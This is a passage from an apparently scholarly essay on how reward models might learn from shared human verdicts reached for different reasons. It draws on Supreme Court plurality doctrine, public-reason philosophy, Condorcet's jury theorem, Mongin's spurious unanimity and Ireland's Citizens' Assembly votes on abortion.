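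In *Hughes v. United States* (2018), the Court could have chosen between these approaches. Marceau (2018), in *Opinion analysis*, quotes Justice Stephen Breyer's remark at oral argument that, if asked to write something better than *Marks*, "I don't know what to say." The Court decided the sentencing question again, this time with a majority opinion, and left *Marks* unchanged. *Exodus from the Land of Confusion* (2020) points out that Sotomayor joined the majority to make the law clear and stable, although she still held her earlier view. The article argues that the Court should abandon *Marks* and stop issuing plurality opinions.

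Two years later, *Ramos v. Louisiana* showed how long the uncertainty can last. In *Apodaca v. Oregon* (1972), the Court let Oregon convict people without a unanimous jury. Four justices thought the Constitution did not require unanimity in any criminal trial. Justice Lewis Powell thought it required unanimity in federal trials but not in state ones. The four dissenters thought it required unanimity in both. So five justices thought the Constitution required unanimity in federal trials, and eight thought state and federal trials had to follow the same rule. Together these majority views implied that Oregon should lose, but it won 5–4.

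In *Ramos*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2020) required unanimity in state trials and found both winning opinions in *Apodaca* "gravely mistaken". The justices disagreed on whether *Apodaca* had ever been a binding precedent. The Federal Docket reports that three said it had not, because Powell wrote only for himself. In dissent, Alito (2020) called *Apodaca* "important and long-established". The Court again did not say how to read plurality decisions in general.

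Lower courts can also diverge quickly. In *June Medical Services v. Russo* (2020), five justices struck down a Louisiana abortion restriction. Four relied on a test from *Whole Woman's Health v. Hellerstedt* (2016). Chief Justice John Roberts supplied the fifth vote out of respect for precedent but rejected that test. Williams (2022) reports that three federal appeals courts soon concluded that Roberts's opinion had effectively overruled *Hellerstedt*, while a fourth concluded that *Hellerstedt* still stood. In *Plurality Decisions and the Ambiguity of Precedential Authority*, Williams writes that the effect of plurality decisions has long confused both the Supreme Court and the lower courts.

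The legal scholar Ryan Williams offers an alternative in *Questioning Marks* (2017), which treats plurality decisions as incompletely theorized agreements in Sunstein's sense. Williams would have such a decision bind lower courts only in the overlap of the sets above, where every rationale that supported the original result leads to the same result in the new case.

This is probably the closest legal equivalent to extending a shared verdict to new cases. Under Williams's approach, the earlier refusals would not settle the case of the letter that leaves out a theft. The groups' reasons conflict there, so someone would have to make a new decision. The drawback is that past decisions would give less guidance. The approach also requires knowing the groups' reasons, so a developer who has recorded only their choices can't use it.

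### How often later courts follow these rulings

In a 2009 article, *Uncertain Precedent*, the political scientist Pamela Corley studied how federal appeals courts responded to a sample of plurality opinions. She proposed that a ruling's legal importance should affect how courts treat it, and counted a ruling as important if it struck down a statute or overturned a precedent. Sanchez also summarizes Corley's 2010 work on concurring opinions, which justices write separately while supporting the result. Corley found that lower courts complied more with concurrences that expanded on the majority's reasoning than with those that disputed it.

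Hitt built on Corley's work with a much larger study of the doctrinal paradox. He used voting patterns and the number of legal issues to find plurality decisions likely to be paradoxes. Third-year law students then read the opinions to check whether a majority had rejected every rationale for the result. They confirmed 146 paradoxes, and Hitt compared these with the other precedents in a set of 7,417 from 1946 to 2010.

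His main measure was how often later courts "followed" a precedent. Editors at Shepard's Citations, a legal index, use this label only when a later majority opinion expressly relies on the earlier case. Hitt also counted citations of every kind, including critical ones. He adjusted for the age and subject of each precedent, whether experts considered it important, and several other features. His regression coefficients translate into these differences between paradoxes and otherwise similar precedents:

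| Later court | Times followed | Citations of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 24% fewer | 23% more |
| Appeals courts | 29% fewer | 11% fewer (not statistically significant) |
| District courts | 46% fewer | 32% fewer |

The estimates are imprecise, but they show courts at every level following these rulings less often. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 25% to 61% for district courts and from about 5% to 47% for appeals courts. Supreme Court justices cite these rulings more but rely on them less. Hitt takes this to mean that they keep returning to unclear rulings to criticize or clarify them.

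*Farmer v. Brennan* is at the other extreme. It gave lower courts a two-part test for when prison officials are liable for violence between prisoners. District courts have followed it nearly 10,000 times, compared with an average of 57 for all the precedents in the study, while only three Supreme Court opinions have cited it. Its clear test surely helped, but prisoners also file many lawsuits, which gives courts more occasions to use it.

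Hitt's results don't isolate the effect of conflicting reasons. All 146 paradoxes were plurality decisions, and he did not adjust separately for whether a precedent had a majority opinion. Courts may have followed these cases less because no opinion had five votes, whether or not a majority had rejected every rationale. Either explanation is a reason not to rely on results alone.

The cases may also have been harder from the start. *Explaining plurality decisions* examined every Supreme Court case from the 1953 to 2006 terms and found that pluralities were more likely in constitutional disputes over civil liberties. In Hitt's data, about 68% of paradoxes concerned criminal procedure, civil rights or the First Amendment, compared with about 45% of other decisions. Hitt adjusted for subject, but two cases on the same subject can differ greatly in how much they divide judges.

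A judge who dislikes a ruling can more easily avoid it when its authority is uncertain, and may sometimes be right to do so, so following a precedent less often doesn't necessarily mean deciding cases badly. The shared results also kept a good deal of influence. The estimate implies that even district court judges followed paradoxes a little more than half as often as comparable precedents.

### From later courts to reward models

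A reward model scoring responses to a new prompt is in some ways like a court applying *Tidewater*, but the court can read the justices' opinions, while the usual preference dataset contains no reasons. The legal record is therefore more direct evidence of what happens when reasons conflict than of what happens when they are missing.

A closer match is the summary affirmance, in which the Supreme Court upholds a lower court's judgment without writing an opinion. In *Mandel v. Bradley* (1977), the Court said that these decisions settle only the precise issues that were before it and had to be decided. Lower courts may not assume that the justices adopted the reasoning behind the judgment they upheld. Reward-model training has no comparable limit on what can be inferred from a judgment.

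A court trying to understand *Tidewater* has only one result and nine votes, while a reward model may learn from hundreds of thousands of comparisons. If some comparisons involve misleading omissions and others involve outright lies, the pattern of choices can reveal a distinction that no single case would. The model could therefore predict people's choices much better than a court, though training experiments would have to show how often that happens. More comparisons won't help if they all leave the same distinction untested. Where groups have different reasons, the pattern that best predicts their combined choices may not match any principle that a majority accepts.

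A judge also has to explain which opinion controls and why. Lawyers learned from these explanations that the appeals courts disagreed about *Freeman*, and the Supreme Court could then take up the question in *Hughes*. A reward model gives only a score, so a developer has to look for such disagreements deliberately. One way is to train several reward models on the same comparisons from different random starting points, then see where their scores for new answers differ. This would miss any mistake that all the models share. Where the scores differ, the developer could show the new case to people from each group and ask for their reasons as well as their choices.

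## Philosophical and formal arguments on what a shared verdict is worth

Annotators could have authority, like a judge, or supply evidence, like an expert witness, which are two of the roles that Coyne distinguishes. A judge's ruling binds the parties even when it is mistaken, because the judge has the power to decide. An expert witness has no such power, and a court should rely on the testimony only as far as it is likely to be correct. Annotators with authority give developers a direct reason to act, while those who supply evidence give them only a reason to believe something, for example that an answer is harmful, and leave them to decide what to do about it.

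Coyne thinks the right role for a shared verdict depends on the question. It should serve as evidence on whether an assistant has stated a medication dose correctly, but as authority on whether the assistant should take a stance in a political controversy, because that choice affects the whole community and reasonable people disagree about it. Coyne holds that a verdict cannot serve as evidence where no independent standard settles the question.

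Agreement among annotators means something different in each role. If they are checking a dose, their agreement suggests that they are all tracking the same fact. Coyne warns developers not to use agreement as a quality check when annotators are deciding on behalf of a divided public, since faithful representatives of that public would often disagree. Representatives usually settle matters by majority vote, so a developer who wants every group's approval needs a further argument, which political philosophers have developed.

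### Rules that every person can accept

Philosophers in the public reason tradition, including Rawls, argue that the rules of people's common life should be acceptable to everyone who has to live under them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* places this standard between consent and truth. A rule can meet the standard even if nobody ever agreed to it, and a true moral principle can fail it if some people have no reason of their own to accept the principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* states it as a condition on coercive laws:

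A law is justified to the public exactly when every member i has a good enough reason, Rᵢ, for accepting it.

The subscript on R lets each person have a different reason. If we replace "member" with "group" and "law" with "answer", the condition is close to the shared-verdict target. The main difference is that the philosophers ask what people have good reason to accept, while a reward model learns from what people actually chose.

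In Rawls's later work, citizens justify political principles, such as freedom of religion, in two stages. They first work out the principles from ideas they share as citizens. Each then checks whether their own religion or moral philosophy also supports them. A Catholic might support religious freedom because faith has no value unless people choose it freely, and an atheist might support it because governments are bad judges of theology. A society has an overlapping consensus when its main outlooks all support the same principles. These principles are fairly general, unlike the case outcomes that interested Sunstein.

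Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a mere truce, or modus vivendi. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe both thought that rulers had a duty to uphold the true religion and repress false ones. Where they tolerated each other, it was because neither side could win, and either might have returned to persecution once it was strong enough. In an overlapping consensus, a group would keep supporting religious freedom even after gaining the power to abolish it, because its own morality requires it to.

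Annotators who work alone comparing answers have little to bargain over, so their agreement is unlikely to be a truce. But when representatives negotiate an AI constitution, a group might accept a rule it dislikes because it expects to lose the vote or because it gets another rule in exchange. A developer could privately ask each group whether it would keep the rule if it were writing the constitution by itself. A group that says no will probably try to change the rule when it has more power.

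The French philosopher Jacques Maritain told the best-known story about people who agree for different reasons. In the late 1940s, he was involved in UNESCO's work on human rights while the United Nations was preparing the Universal Declaration. When someone at one meeting was astonished that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, those people answered that they agreed "on condition that no one asks us why". Maritain thought such practical agreement was possible and worth having, although he was convinced that his own justification was the correct one. The story doesn't show whether these people had an overlapping consensus, in which each of them believed in the rights, or a truce, in which they went along only because objecting would have had bad consequences for them.

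Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at DeepMind, applies Rawls's idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. He argues that developers should look for a fair way to choose principles instead of looking for the true moral theory. Even if someone found the true theory, they could not expect to persuade everybody by evidence and argument, so building it into a powerful technology would impose it on those who disagreed. Human rights are one candidate for a global overlapping consensus. Some people support them because they think human life is sacred, others because they see them as a contract between citizens and the state, and others because rights have a good record of protecting welfare.

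But human rights may give an assistant little guidance. Rights against harm, such as the right not to be tortured, have wide support but rule out only a limited class of actions. Developers could learn more about what to aim for from rights to goods and services, but fewer people accept those rights. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat individuals, so they hardly apply to something like a false job reference.

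Gabriel also considers a survey of 84 AI ethics documents, which found that they converged on five principles (transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy) but disagreed about what the principles meant, whom they covered and how to carry them out. Companies and other private bodies had written the largest share, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little representation. Gabriel accepts that people may support a principle for different reasons, but he wants them to mean the same thing by it. He concludes that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI "may be premature". A real consensus would have to include many cultures, give concrete guidance, and keep people's support after they have seen the principles in practice.

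Collecting verdicts on cases helps with the second of these requirements, since "do not write this letter" is about as concrete as guidance can be. It helps with the last only if the developer returns to the same groups after the assistant has been in use for a while.

### Whether the reasons must be shareable

Philosophers called convergence theorists, most prominently Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier, think a law can be justified to different people by different reasons. A trade can work the same way. If one person has apples and wants bananas, and another has bananas and wants apples, each has a good reason to trade, and neither needs to understand the other's tastes. On this view, a religious reason can help to justify a law, as long as people who don't share the religion have sufficient reasons of their own.

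Gaus starts from everyday morality. When we demand that someone keep a promise and resent them for breaking it, we assume they had reason to keep it. People with different justified beliefs have different reasons, so a demand on someone must rest on that person's own reasons. Vallier (2010), in *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason*, adds that requiring shared reasons disadvantages communities of faith and shows less respect for pluralism.

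Consensus theorists such as Jonathan Quong think citizens must be able to share the justifying reasons. Even *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism*, which defends the convergence view, acknowledges that the consensus view is more common. The views differ over which of three standards a reason must meet. In the false reference case, the religious group's belief that God forbids false witness is *intelligible* if outsiders can see that it is a good reason by the group's own standards. It is *accessible* only if it counts as a good reason for the group by standards that everyone shares, and most appeals to scripture would fail that test. The fact that an employer will rely on the letter is *shareable*, because everyone can treat it as a reason for themselves. Convergence theorists typically require only intelligibility, while the strictest consensus theorists require shareability.

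Quong argues that if a society justifies its basic terms by a doctrine that some citizens reasonably reject, those terms are unfair to them. He also objects that convergence can be insincere. If an atheist tells the religious group to support the refusal because God forbids false witness, the atheist is offering a reason he thinks is worthless, which looks more like manipulation than respect. Convergence theorists can reply that nobody has to do this, because each group can rely on its own reason without recommending it to anyone else.

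Jürgen Habermas holds that a moral norm is valid only if everyone affected could jointly accept, without coercion, its foreseeable consequences for each person's interests. He thinks people must actually argue with one another to find this out, because discussion can change what they take their interests to be. Annotators who choose the same answer separately have not met this condition, even if their reasons match. Discussion might undo their agreement or resolve their disagreements.

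The convergence view is a reasonable basis for choosing an AI system's answer, because the refusal affects all three groups in the same way whatever their reasons are. Quong's sincerity argument has more force against the explanation that comes with the answer. A language model can guess a user's outlook and offer scripture to one person and welfare statistics to another, whichever will persuade them. An atheist citizen rarely has the chance to do this, but an assistant could do it millions of times a day. A shareable reason, such as the employer's reliance on the letter, avoids the problem.

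Both sides also idealize people to some extent, counting only the reasons a person would have with better information and sounder reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that without this step, someone could block a law out of laziness, spite or confusion. But a perfectly informed and rational version of a person would be so unlike the actual person that the latter may see no reason to care what the idealized version would accept. Many theorists therefore now use a moderate standard of adequate information. Annotation data is not idealized in this way, so a group may have rejected an answer because of a simple mistake.

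Two features of public justification theory fit AI training badly. First, it is mainly a standard for coercion, and an assistant that declines to write a letter coerces nobody, since the user can still write it. Gaus extends the standard to moral demands that no one enforces, so it might cover an assistant that tells users their requests are wrong, but the extension is controversial. Second, many theorists combine the standard with a presumption in favor of liberty, so if no version of a law is acceptable to everyone, there is no law and people remain free. A reward model has no such neutral fallback. When every available answer is unacceptable to some group, the assistant still has to do something, and some groups may reject a refusal too. Letting each group veto answers can therefore deprive people of help.

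### Living together without agreement

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, doubt that people's values would converge even with unlimited time and information. Their evidence is that many moral disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think. They call the belief that values would converge the "Axiom of Rational Convergence" and compare it to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. AI researchers could likewise drop the axiom and treat disagreement as permanent.

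The quilt in the title of Leibo and colleagues' paper comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing together many different patches. On this view, courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise hold a society together, and it doesn't need common values. People may obey a rule because they accept the procedure behind it, because the state forces them to, because it serves their interests, or because they have always done so. Rawls would have called much of this a truce, but Leibo and colleagues think a society can function on that basis. Instead of asking how to align AI with human values, they would ask "How can we live together?"

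A shared-verdict target does not depend on the axiom, because it does not require groups to agree about values. But another objection from Leibo and colleagues does apply to it. They argue that a system that has to be acceptable in every setting must follow the rules of the strictest one, and so becomes bland. A mildly offensive joke might be fine from a comedy-writing assistant but not from a technical support assistant. Leibo and colleagues would let communities shape the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society, and divide authority over AI among users, developers, platforms and regulators.

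This is similar to training a separate reward for each group, and it has the same problem when a decision affects outsiders. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that communities' norms often affect people outside them, as when a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. They expect institutions to manage such conflicts, but an institution still has to decide which norm prevails. Their argument is therefore a good reason to seek shared verdicts only on matters that cross community boundaries, such as letters that strangers will rely on, but a much weaker reason to stop seeking them on those matters.

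### Independent routes to the same answer

If a question has a correct answer, agreement can be evidence about it. Suppose three groups consider whether refusing a certain request is right. Each group is correct 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and before hearing from them we think refusal is as likely to be right as wrong. If refusal is right, the probability that all three favor it is 0.7³ = 0.343. If refusal is wrong, the probability that all three favor it by mistake is 0.3³ = 0.027. When all three do favor it, the probability that it is right is

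0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027) ≈ 0.93.

A two-to-one vote would leave the probability at 70%, the same as hearing from one group, because two of the opposing votes cancel out.

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published the general result, now called the jury theorem. If voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 78% of the time, and in a group of eleven, 92% of the time. The effect reverses for voters who are usually wrong. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right only 35% of the time.

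Different reasons matter here because they make independent errors more plausible. If all three groups opposed the letter because they had read the same study of bad hires, one flaw in the study would mislead them all. A mistake in theology is unlikely to affect an economist's estimate of the harm to employers. This is the best argument for valuing verdicts that people reach for different reasons, and it gives a developer a reason to seek out annotators who think differently. Coyne similarly argues that, for facts such as harmfulness, having a wide range of annotators matters more than matching the population's proportions, since people in different situations notice different harms.

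A prejudice common to all the groups can remove this support completely. If it makes every group favor refusal whether refusal is right or wrong, their agreement is certain in advance, so the probability that refusal is right stays at 50%. Even a small chance of such a prejudice greatly weakens the support. The table gives the probability that refusal is right when every group favors it, for the same groups but with a 10% chance that the question triggers a prejudice of this kind.

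| Number of groups, all in favor | Errors certainly independent | 10% chance of a common prejudice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 66% |
| 3 | 93% | 77% |
| 5 | 99% | 71% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 56% |

In the right-hand column, adding groups eventually makes unanimity less convincing. Ten independent groups with 70% accuracy would all be right less than 3% of the time, so when all ten agree, a shared prejudice is the more likely explanation. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but a developer should be suspicious of perfect agreement on a question that people normally find difficult.

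Different reasons do not guarantee independent judgments either. In the 1950s, many American clergymen condemned homosexuality as a sin, psychiatrists classified it as an illness, and legislators treated it as a threat to public order. Most of these people probably started from the same hostility and found reasons for it in their own fields. A developer could check for this by testing whether a group's stated reason predicts its verdicts in other cases. Someone who really opposes a practice because it harms people should drop the objection when the harm is absent, and should object to other practices that cause the same harm.

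Condorcet's calculation also assumes that each judgment contains some information. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on sixty years of survey research to argue that annotators often have no real opinion and answer only because the task requires it. An annotator who picks at random is right half the time and adds no information. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority judgment of whether a prompt was harmful flipped in 18.6% of cases, and average ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale.

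Annotators may also choose the same answer while judging different questions. For example, some may take "helpful" to mean informative while others take it to mean emotionally supportive. Checking each annotator's consistency over time would not reveal this, because each applies a consistent meaning. Detecting it would take interviews or a comparison of how the two groups respond to many different items.

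### Agreement that depends on someone being wrong

Sometimes people agree only because their beliefs contradict each other. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn. Each values winning at +1, losing (which is fatal) at −5 and calling off the duel at 0. Each thinks he has an 85% chance of winning, so each expects

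0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = +0.10.

This is better than 0, so both want to fight. But their chances of winning cannot add up to 170%. Let p be the probability that the first man wins. He wants to fight only if p − 5(1 − p) is above 0, which requires p to be above 5/6, or about 83%. The second man wants to fight only if p is below 1/6, or about 17%. No value of p satisfies both conditions. If they agree on p, whatever its value, their expected values add up to −4, so at least one of them expects to lose 2 or more.

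Economists normally accept the Pareto principle, under which society should prefer one option to another if everyone in it does. By this principle, society should prefer that the men fight the duel. Gilboa and colleagues argue that society shouldn't use the men's agreement to justify the duel, though they don't claim that it should be forbidden.

The term "spurious unanimity" comes from the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) imagines a poor country deciding whether to let an international organization build a bridge to its richer neighbor. One group of citizens expects foreign goods and people to pour in and destroy the old way of life, and would welcome the change. Another wants to keep the old ways and expects the bridge to leave them intact while adding a little convenience, because the neighbor's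 businesses will ignore such a small country. Everyone supports the bridge. Mongin thinks the organization should give this agreement no weight, because the two groups' reasons conflict and the agreement doesn't show which to follow.

Mongin shows that, in the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, such cases arise whenever two rational people assign different probabilities to events and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders.

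They also create a formal problem for anyone who wants a model to respect every unanimous verdict. Suppose the model must choose as a consistent rational agent would, with one set of probabilities and one set of values. Mongin proved in 1995 that, under some technical conditions, such a model can respect every unanimous strict preference only by copying one individual's probabilities or one individual's values. Such a model cannot satisfy a stronger version of the Pareto principle, which also covers cases where some people are indifferent. A developer who treats all unanimous verdicts as binding may therefore have to give up either consistency or equal treatment of the groups.

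Gilboa and colleagues avoid this result by narrowing the principle so that society must follow unanimity only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes involved. Society's values must then be a weighted sum of individuals' values, and its probabilities a weighted sum of individuals' probabilities. With equal weights, society would give each duelist a 50% chance of winning and value either man's victory at (1 − 5)/2 = −2. It would prefer no duel, even though both men want one. Later work relaxes the assumption that people have exact probabilities. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), for example, studies how society should form its beliefs when each person has a range of probabilities in mind.

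### Checking agreement against shared facts

People can agree across different values without anyone being mistaken. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, compare three deals:

- Alice likes apples more than bananas, Bob likes bananas more than apples, and they trade fruit.
- Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill thinks there is a one-third chance, and they bet a dollar each.
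- Agnes thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success but won't risk her own money. Barry, an investor, thinks the chance is 30%. He puts in $1 million, which he will lose if the company fails, for half of a $10 million profit if it succeeds.

The fruit trade rests on tastes, which cannot be wrong, but the bet makes sense to both sides only if they disagree about oil, so at least one of them is mistaken. Agnes and Barry also disagree about the facts, but their deal doesn't depend on that disagreement. Barry gains on average whenever the chance of success is above one in six, and Agnes gains at any chance above zero, so both would accept the deal if they shared Barry's estimate, Agnes's, or anything in between. The 2013 paper therefore adds a condition to the Pareto principle. Everyone must prefer the option, and there must be at least one belief that, if they all shared it, would lead them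 all to prefer the option.

A developer can use this condition to test a shared verdict by checking whether the groups still agree once they share the same facts. The developer has to separate what each group expects to happen from how much the group cares about it, then ask every group for its verdict again under the same expectations.

Suppose an assistant attaches raw safety data to every answer about a vaccine. Group A approves because it wants more people to take the vaccine and thinks the data will reassure them. Group B approves because it wants fewer people to take it and thinks the data will frighten them. Let p be the probability that the data increases vaccination, and let each group value the outcome it wants at +1 and the opposite outcome at −1. Group A's expected value is 2p − 1 and group B's is 1 − 2p. These add up to zero, so no shared p makes both positive, and the agreement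 is spurious in the same way as in the duel.

Suppose both groups also value openness for its own sake, at 0.4. Group A's expected value becomes 2p − 0.6 and group B's becomes 1.4 − 2p, so both are positive when p is between 30% and 70%. The agreement now meets the 2013 condition, because some shared beliefs support it. But if good studies showed that the data raised vaccination in 90% of comparable cases, group B would change its mind.

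A developer therefore needs two versions of the test. An agreement passes the weaker version if there is some belief that would support it if everyone shared that belief. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler chose this version partly because it requires knowing only what people value, not what they believe. It suits questions on which the evidence is poor, such as the price of oil next year. An agreement passes the stronger version if the groups would still agree given the best evidence available, and a developer should use this version wherever such evidence exists. The agreement about the false reference easily passes the weaker version. It might fail the stronger one, because the people who worry about bad hires might change their minds if they learned that this friend would do the job well, while those who object to lying would not.

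Mongin is more wary of agreement between people with different values. In another version of his bridge example, everyone knows that the old way of life will disappear and the poor will live more comfortably. One group, which he calls the cynics, welcomes the end of the old ways but sees the comfort of the poor as a drawback, because the poor might then demand political power. A second group, the sentimentalists, welcomes the comfort and regrets the loss of the old ways. Each group thinks the benefit outweighs the drawback, so both support the bridge. Although the groups agree on all the facts, Mongin still calls their unanimity spurious, because an observer who approves of the bridge has to side with one group's reasons against the other's.

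This is convincing if we treat the verdict as evidence. Each group counts as a benefit what the other counts as a harm, so their agreement is weak evidence that the bridge is good. The argument is less convincing if the citizens have the authority to decide. Mongin sets aside the principle that a people may govern itself, and allows that voters can legitimately elect a president whom many of them did not prefer. The two groups may be entitled to their bridge, just as Alice and Bob are entitled to trade fruit.

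Opposed reasons also make a shared verdict a bad guide to new cases. If the next proposal is a ferry that helps the poor and leaves the old ways alone, the cynics will oppose it. In the false reference case, the groups' reasons are different but not opposed. Someone who objects to lying does not think harming employers is good, and can usually accept the other groups' reasons in addition to their own.

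Giving everyone the same published facts may not be enough, because people also know things they have not told each other. Mongin's example is an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, say 10%. Two people each draw a ball, look at it, put it back and tell nobody the color. Both draw white. An observer then asks each whether the total number of white balls drawn is probably even. Each thinks the other probably drew black, which would make the total one, so each puts the chance of an even total at 10%. But the total is two. The observer, who knows how the two people reason, can work out from their answers that both drew white and that their unanimous opinion is false.

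Something similar could happen with safety judgments. Suppose a machine can tolerate one fault but not two, and faults are rare. Two inspectors each find a different fault, assume it is the only one, and approve the machine. A reward model trained on their approvals would learn that machines like this are safe. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) finds that even the narrowed unanimity rule of 2004 can recommend an option that everyone would reject after pooling what they know. The remedy is to collect each person's observations along with the verdict, or to let people talk before they decide.

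The test also requires someone to say what the facts are. Leibo and colleagues reject a sharp line between fact and opinion because communities differ in what they count as evidence. They accept that better information can resolve some disagreements, presumably including the one over whether safety data raises vaccination rates. But the third group in the reference case believes that God forbids false witness. If a developer treats this as a factual claim and replaces it with the view of most scientists, the group loses its reason for the verdict and no longer exists as a distinct group. If the developer instead treats every belief as a value, it cannot criticize the duelists' confidence either. A workable rule would be to correct only those beliefs that the groups themselves agree how to check. This would leave the religious group's reason alone but still correct the duelists' confidence,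 since both duelists know that they cannot both win.

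## Field evidence from citizens' assemblies

Two inspectors who each know of a different fault may both approve an unsafe machine, but they can avoid this mistake by talking before they decide. A citizens' assembly applies the same idea to politics by giving ordinary people with different moral views the same evidence and having them discuss a public question before they vote. Records of past assemblies therefore give some evidence about what happens to shared verdicts when people hear each other's reasons.

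The organizers of a citizens' assembly choose members by lot, then adjust the selection so the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and similar traits. Over several days or weekends, members hear from experts, and often from campaigners and people affected by the issue. They meet in small groups to discuss what they have heard, usually with a facilitator who makes sure everyone gets to speak. At the end they vote on recommendations, and politicians decide whether to act on them.

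### Ireland's votes on abortion

In 1983, Irish voters added the Eighth Amendment to their constitution. The resulting Article 40.3.3 recognized the right to life of the unborn "with due regard to the equal right to life of the mother" (quoted in Carolan, *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly*, 2017). By 2016, the law allowed abortion only when a pregnancy endangered the woman's life, including through suicide. The Irish parliament, the Oireachtas, asked a new Citizens' Assembly to consider the amendment. An earlier Irish convention had included both citizens and politicians (Carnegie UK, *Citizens' Assembly of Ireland*, 2026). The new assembly had 99 citizens, an independent chair and, according to Participedia, no politicians.

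Mary Laffoy, the judge who chaired Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, described its work on the Eighth Amendment to a parliamentary committee in testimony published by the Oireachtas (2017). A polling company recruited members to match the census. The members met for five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017, and heard from 25 experts, 17 advocacy and representative groups, and six women affected by the amendment. Laffoy scheduled neutral experts first and advocates near the end, so that members wouldn't have to wonder whether an agenda lay behind each fact. She made an exception for ethics, on which members heard both pro-life and pro-choice speakers.

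The members voted on the final weekend. According to the official transcript (Citizens' Assembly, 2017), they voted 79 to 12 against keeping Article 40.3.3 in full on the first ballot, and 50 to 39 to replace or amend it rather than simply delete it on the second. On the third, they chose between giving parliament the sole power to make law on abortion and putting rules about abortion into the constitution itself. Parliamentary control won by 51 to 38, as The Irish Times reported in *Assembly votes to mandate Oireachtas to legislate for abortion*.

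The last ballot, the Citizens' Assembly's *Ballot 4B*, asked when abortion should be lawful. The organizers' draft listed eight grounds, and the list grew to thirteen after members discussed it. For each ground, a member could choose "never", "up to 12 weeks", "up to 22 weeks", no time limit, or no opinion. Eighty-eight members voted. The percentages below leave out anyone who gave no opinion.

| Ground | Should be lawful | Most popular time limit |
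|---|---|---|
| Real and substantial physical risk to the woman's life | 99% | None |
| Real and substantial risk to her life by suicide | 95% | None |
| Serious risk to her physical health | 93% | None |
| Serious risk to her health | 91% | None |
| Serious risk to her mental health | 90% | None |
| Pregnancy as a result of rape | 89% | 22 weeks, on the chair's casting vote |
| Fetal abnormality likely to cause death before or shortly after birth | 89% | None |
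| Significant fetal abnormality not likely to cause such a death | 80% | 22 weeks |
| Risk to her physical health | 79% | None |
| Risk to her mental health | 78% | 22 weeks |
| Risk to her health | 78% | 22 weeks |
| Socioeconomic reasons | 72% | 22 weeks |
| No restriction as to reasons | 64% | 12 weeks |

The assembly therefore recommended a constitutional clause leaving abortion to parliament, and a law allowing abortion for any reason. In May 2018, 66.4% of voters approved the constitutional change in a referendum, which the Citizens' Assembly describes as a result of its work. A law passed later that year allows abortion on request up to 12 weeks.

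The referendum question was most similar to the assembly's first ballot, in which 87% voted for change, about twenty points more than in the referendum. The evidence may have changed members' minds, or people who wanted change may have been more willing to give up five weekends. The ballots can't distinguish between these explanations because members voted only at the end.

### What the Irish ballots show about reasons

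Voting on separate grounds gives more information than a single vote for or against abortion would. Eighty-two members voted to allow abortion when the woman's life was at physical risk, and 52 voted to allow it without restriction, so at least 30 accepted the first and not the second. For those members, the woman's reason for ending the pregnancy mattered, and parliament can get a fair idea from the table of which reasons they would accept.

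But a ground is only a condition for a lawful abortion, and members could have different justifications for accepting it. In the case of pregnancy after rape, one member might think that a woman has no duty to continue a pregnancy she never risked by choice. Another might want to spare her further trauma, and a third might think early abortion is acceptable in any case. All three could vote "lawful", but they have different reasons to care how far the pregnancy has advanced. Although 89% of members accepted this ground, they split on its time limit in the next question, with 23 choosing 12 weeks, 25 choosing 22 weeks and 25 choosing no limit. Laffoy had to break the tie. Different justifications would explain the split, though we can't confirm this from the ballots.

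The organizers also announced a separate total for each ground. Each member's ballot listed all thirteen grounds on one sheet, so it showed how that member's views fitted together. The totals do not show this, and a developer who publishes only the approval rate for each answer loses the same information.

The recommendations aren't entirely consistent with each other either. The last ballot also asked members whether they agreed that the law should not distinguish between a woman's physical and mental health. Sixty agreed and 23 disagreed. But for risks not described as serious, the most popular choice was no time limit for physical health and a 22-week limit for mental health. The assembly thus recommended a distinction that 72% of its members had just rejected. This could happen without any member being inconsistent, because support for having no time limit fell from 28 votes for physical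 health to 20 for mental health, and all eight lost votes could have come from the 23 members who wanted a distinction. In the doctrinal paradox, too, consistent individuals can produce majority decisions that conflict.

The second ballot shows how badly a vote can represent what people want. Lawyers had told members that deleting the article would probably leave parliament free to legislate, but that the courts might instead revive an older implied right to life of the unborn or find that women had a constitutional right to choose. One member later said in open session that they had voted to replace the article to give parliament a legally secure power to act. Other members probably voted to delete it with the same goal, so people who wanted the same thing may have voted on opposite sides because they judged the legal risk differently.

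People who wanted opposite things could also vote together. Laffoy told members that either option might lead to easier access to abortion or to stronger protection for the unborn. The third ballot separated some of them. Only 42 of the members present for it had not voted for replacement on the second ballot, but 51 voted for parliamentary control. So at least nine of the 50 who had voted for replacement must have wanted parliament to decide, and the true number may be much higher.

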